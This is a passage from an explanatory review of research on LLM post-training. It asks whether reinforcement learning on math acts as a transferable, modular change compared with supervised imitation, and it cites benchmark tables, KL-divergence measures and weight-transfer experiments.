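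Calling the missing part "when" can also understate it, because the hybrid gets its timing from a complete reasoning model that has read the whole answer so far. Each choice among 15 kinds of step conveys at most about 4 bits, too little to specify the answer, but a disagreement between the two models can itself reveal that the base model is about to make a mistake. The hybrid also recovered only about half of the improvement for the 7B and 32B ORZ models on both sets of competition problems, so much of their improvement remains unexplained.

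Reinforcement learning may also make good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that a base model given enough attempts at each problem can sometimes do better than the same model after reinforcement learning.

Reading a model's internal activity allows a more direct test. In *Represented but misread*, simple classifiers that read this activity could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model tested, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models still gave poor answers to the same questions. Post-training fixed the answers, as the elicitation view predicts.

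The same study found the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Their internal activity again contained the information, but post-training made their answers less accurate on average. Post-training therefore does more than bring out what a model knows. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the weights responsible for the worse authorship judgments were in the early layers, while those that improved the judgments about truth were in the middle layers.

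We can't tell from the weights alone whether post-training only reorganizes old abilities. *GRRR* reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both leave the singular values of a model's weight matrices almost unchanged and mainly redistribute weight among directions. But a model can keep its singular values and still behave very differently. For example, swapping two rows of a matrix preserves its singular values but swaps the corresponding outputs.

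### What training on mathematics does to other behavior

Modularity is easiest to judge when two models learn the same skill in different ways. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the Qwen3 14B base model on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning on the final answers, and the other two to imitate correct solutions that Qwen3 32B wrote, one with its long reasoning mode on and one with it off. The table gives their scores as percentages. CoQA tests how well a model answers questions asked in conversation.

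| Test | Base | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |

All three versions improved at mathematics. Imitation lowered the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by over a third, while reinforcement learning left it about the same. The base model's 10% on CoQA probably reflects trouble with the answer format, so the IFEval result is better evidence than the CoQA result.

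The researchers also measured how far each version's predictions had moved from the base model's. They had the trained model write an answer, then checked where the base model ranked each token. The base model's first choice has a rank shift of 0, and its fourth choice has a shift of 3. The average shift was 0.98 after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after imitation without long reasoning. On an algebra puzzle, 15 tokens had shifted after reinforcement learning, mostly words such as "Now" and "define", compared with 390 after imitation. These counts are not adjusted for length, and longer answers have more tokens that can shift.

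Averaging the KL divergence from the base model over tokens avoids this problem. On MATH-500, the average was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after imitation without long reasoning. On IFEval, which is unrelated to the training problems, it was 0.019 and 0.283, respectively. By this measure, imitation changed the model's predictions about 4 times as much as reinforcement learning did on MATH-500 and 15 times as much on IFEval. The small change from reinforcement learning also fits the *Logit Grafting* result, in which a transferred shift changed few tokens.

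The difference may depend more on whose text the model learns from than on rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers. Mukherjee and colleagues found similarly sparse weight changes after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, and they think the main cause is training on text close to what the model would already write. If so, imitating a different model's solutions is disruptive because it also teaches that model's habits.

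Reinforcement learning isn't reliably modular either. Training with rewards for checkable tasks left Gnani's model answering questions about Indian-language passages almost entirely in English. Small additions to supervised training can also have side effects. In *Represented but misread*, adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the training data improved the model's judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it made the model tend to mistake human chat messages for AI writing and AI chat messages for human writing.

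### A module, or a change that depends on its host

There is a good case for the modular view if it is limited to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Base models can already perform many reasoning steps, and this training mostly teaches them when to do so. It changes a small share of tokens, usually has little effect on unrelated predictions, and needs very few trainable parameters. On this view, a weight difference fails to transfer to an unrelated model because the two models arrange their weights differently, not because what was learned is specific to one model.

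In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park (2026) recorded each weight change by its effect on the model's function, because the changes that taught different models the same task had no coordinates in common. These records have the same shape for every architecture, and a single calculation can turn one into an operator for another model's last layer. Across six model families and eight tasks, a record from another model produced 74% to 80% of the gain from the recipient's own record.

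However, Park also found that the part of each record specific to one model was about as large as the part the models shared. The 74% to 80% figure comes from a comparison with the recipient's own record, so it does not measure how close the transfer came to the recipient's own training.

Transfer can also fail between checkpoints from a single pretraining run, and differences in how their weights are arranged cannot easily explain this. In OLMo 2 7B, the weight difference from mathematics training on an early checkpoint badly damaged a later checkpoint's arithmetic. The effect of a difference evidently depends on what else the recipient has learned, even when the two models' weights should largely correspond. Reinforcement learning also tends to change many of the same weights in a given model. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, runs with different random seeds shared about 60%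 of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance. This suggests that the pretrained weights help determine which weights the training changes.

The most serious objection is that such a small change can work only because the recipient model already has almost everything else required. Thirteen parameters can improve Qwen's mathematics because they adjust directions the model learned in earlier training. If the same difference also helps another model, one reason may be that both models learned similar abilities from similar text. In that case, the transfer shows at least as much about what the two models have in common as about post-training.

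The modular view fits complete post-training less well. Complete post-training normally includes supervised fine-tuning, often on text by other models, and such fine-tuning does badly on the tests of both modularity and low dimension. Its effects also transfer unevenly. The kinds of transfer that carry over instruction following almost completely often recover less than half of the gain in long reasoning, although a weak donor explains some of the shortfalls. Ponkshe and colleagues found no set of directions that affected safety alone, but other researchers report one, and the dispute is unresolved.

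This evidence makes the modular view plausible for a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics in a model that is already fairly good at mathematics, but the view is unproven for post-training as a whole. Nearly all of the supporting experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights. These experiments are too small to test Lambert's view that elicitation explains less after heavy reinforcement learning.

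A more decisive experiment would combine compression with transfer. Researchers could take one weight difference produced by reinforcement learning, make a second version with a single direction per table, and add each version to a related model without that training. They would then measure mathematical ability, refusals, instruction following and the language of the replies. If the compressed version transferred the mathematical ability and left everything else unchanged, the case for a separable module would be much stronger. None of the studies described here has tried this.
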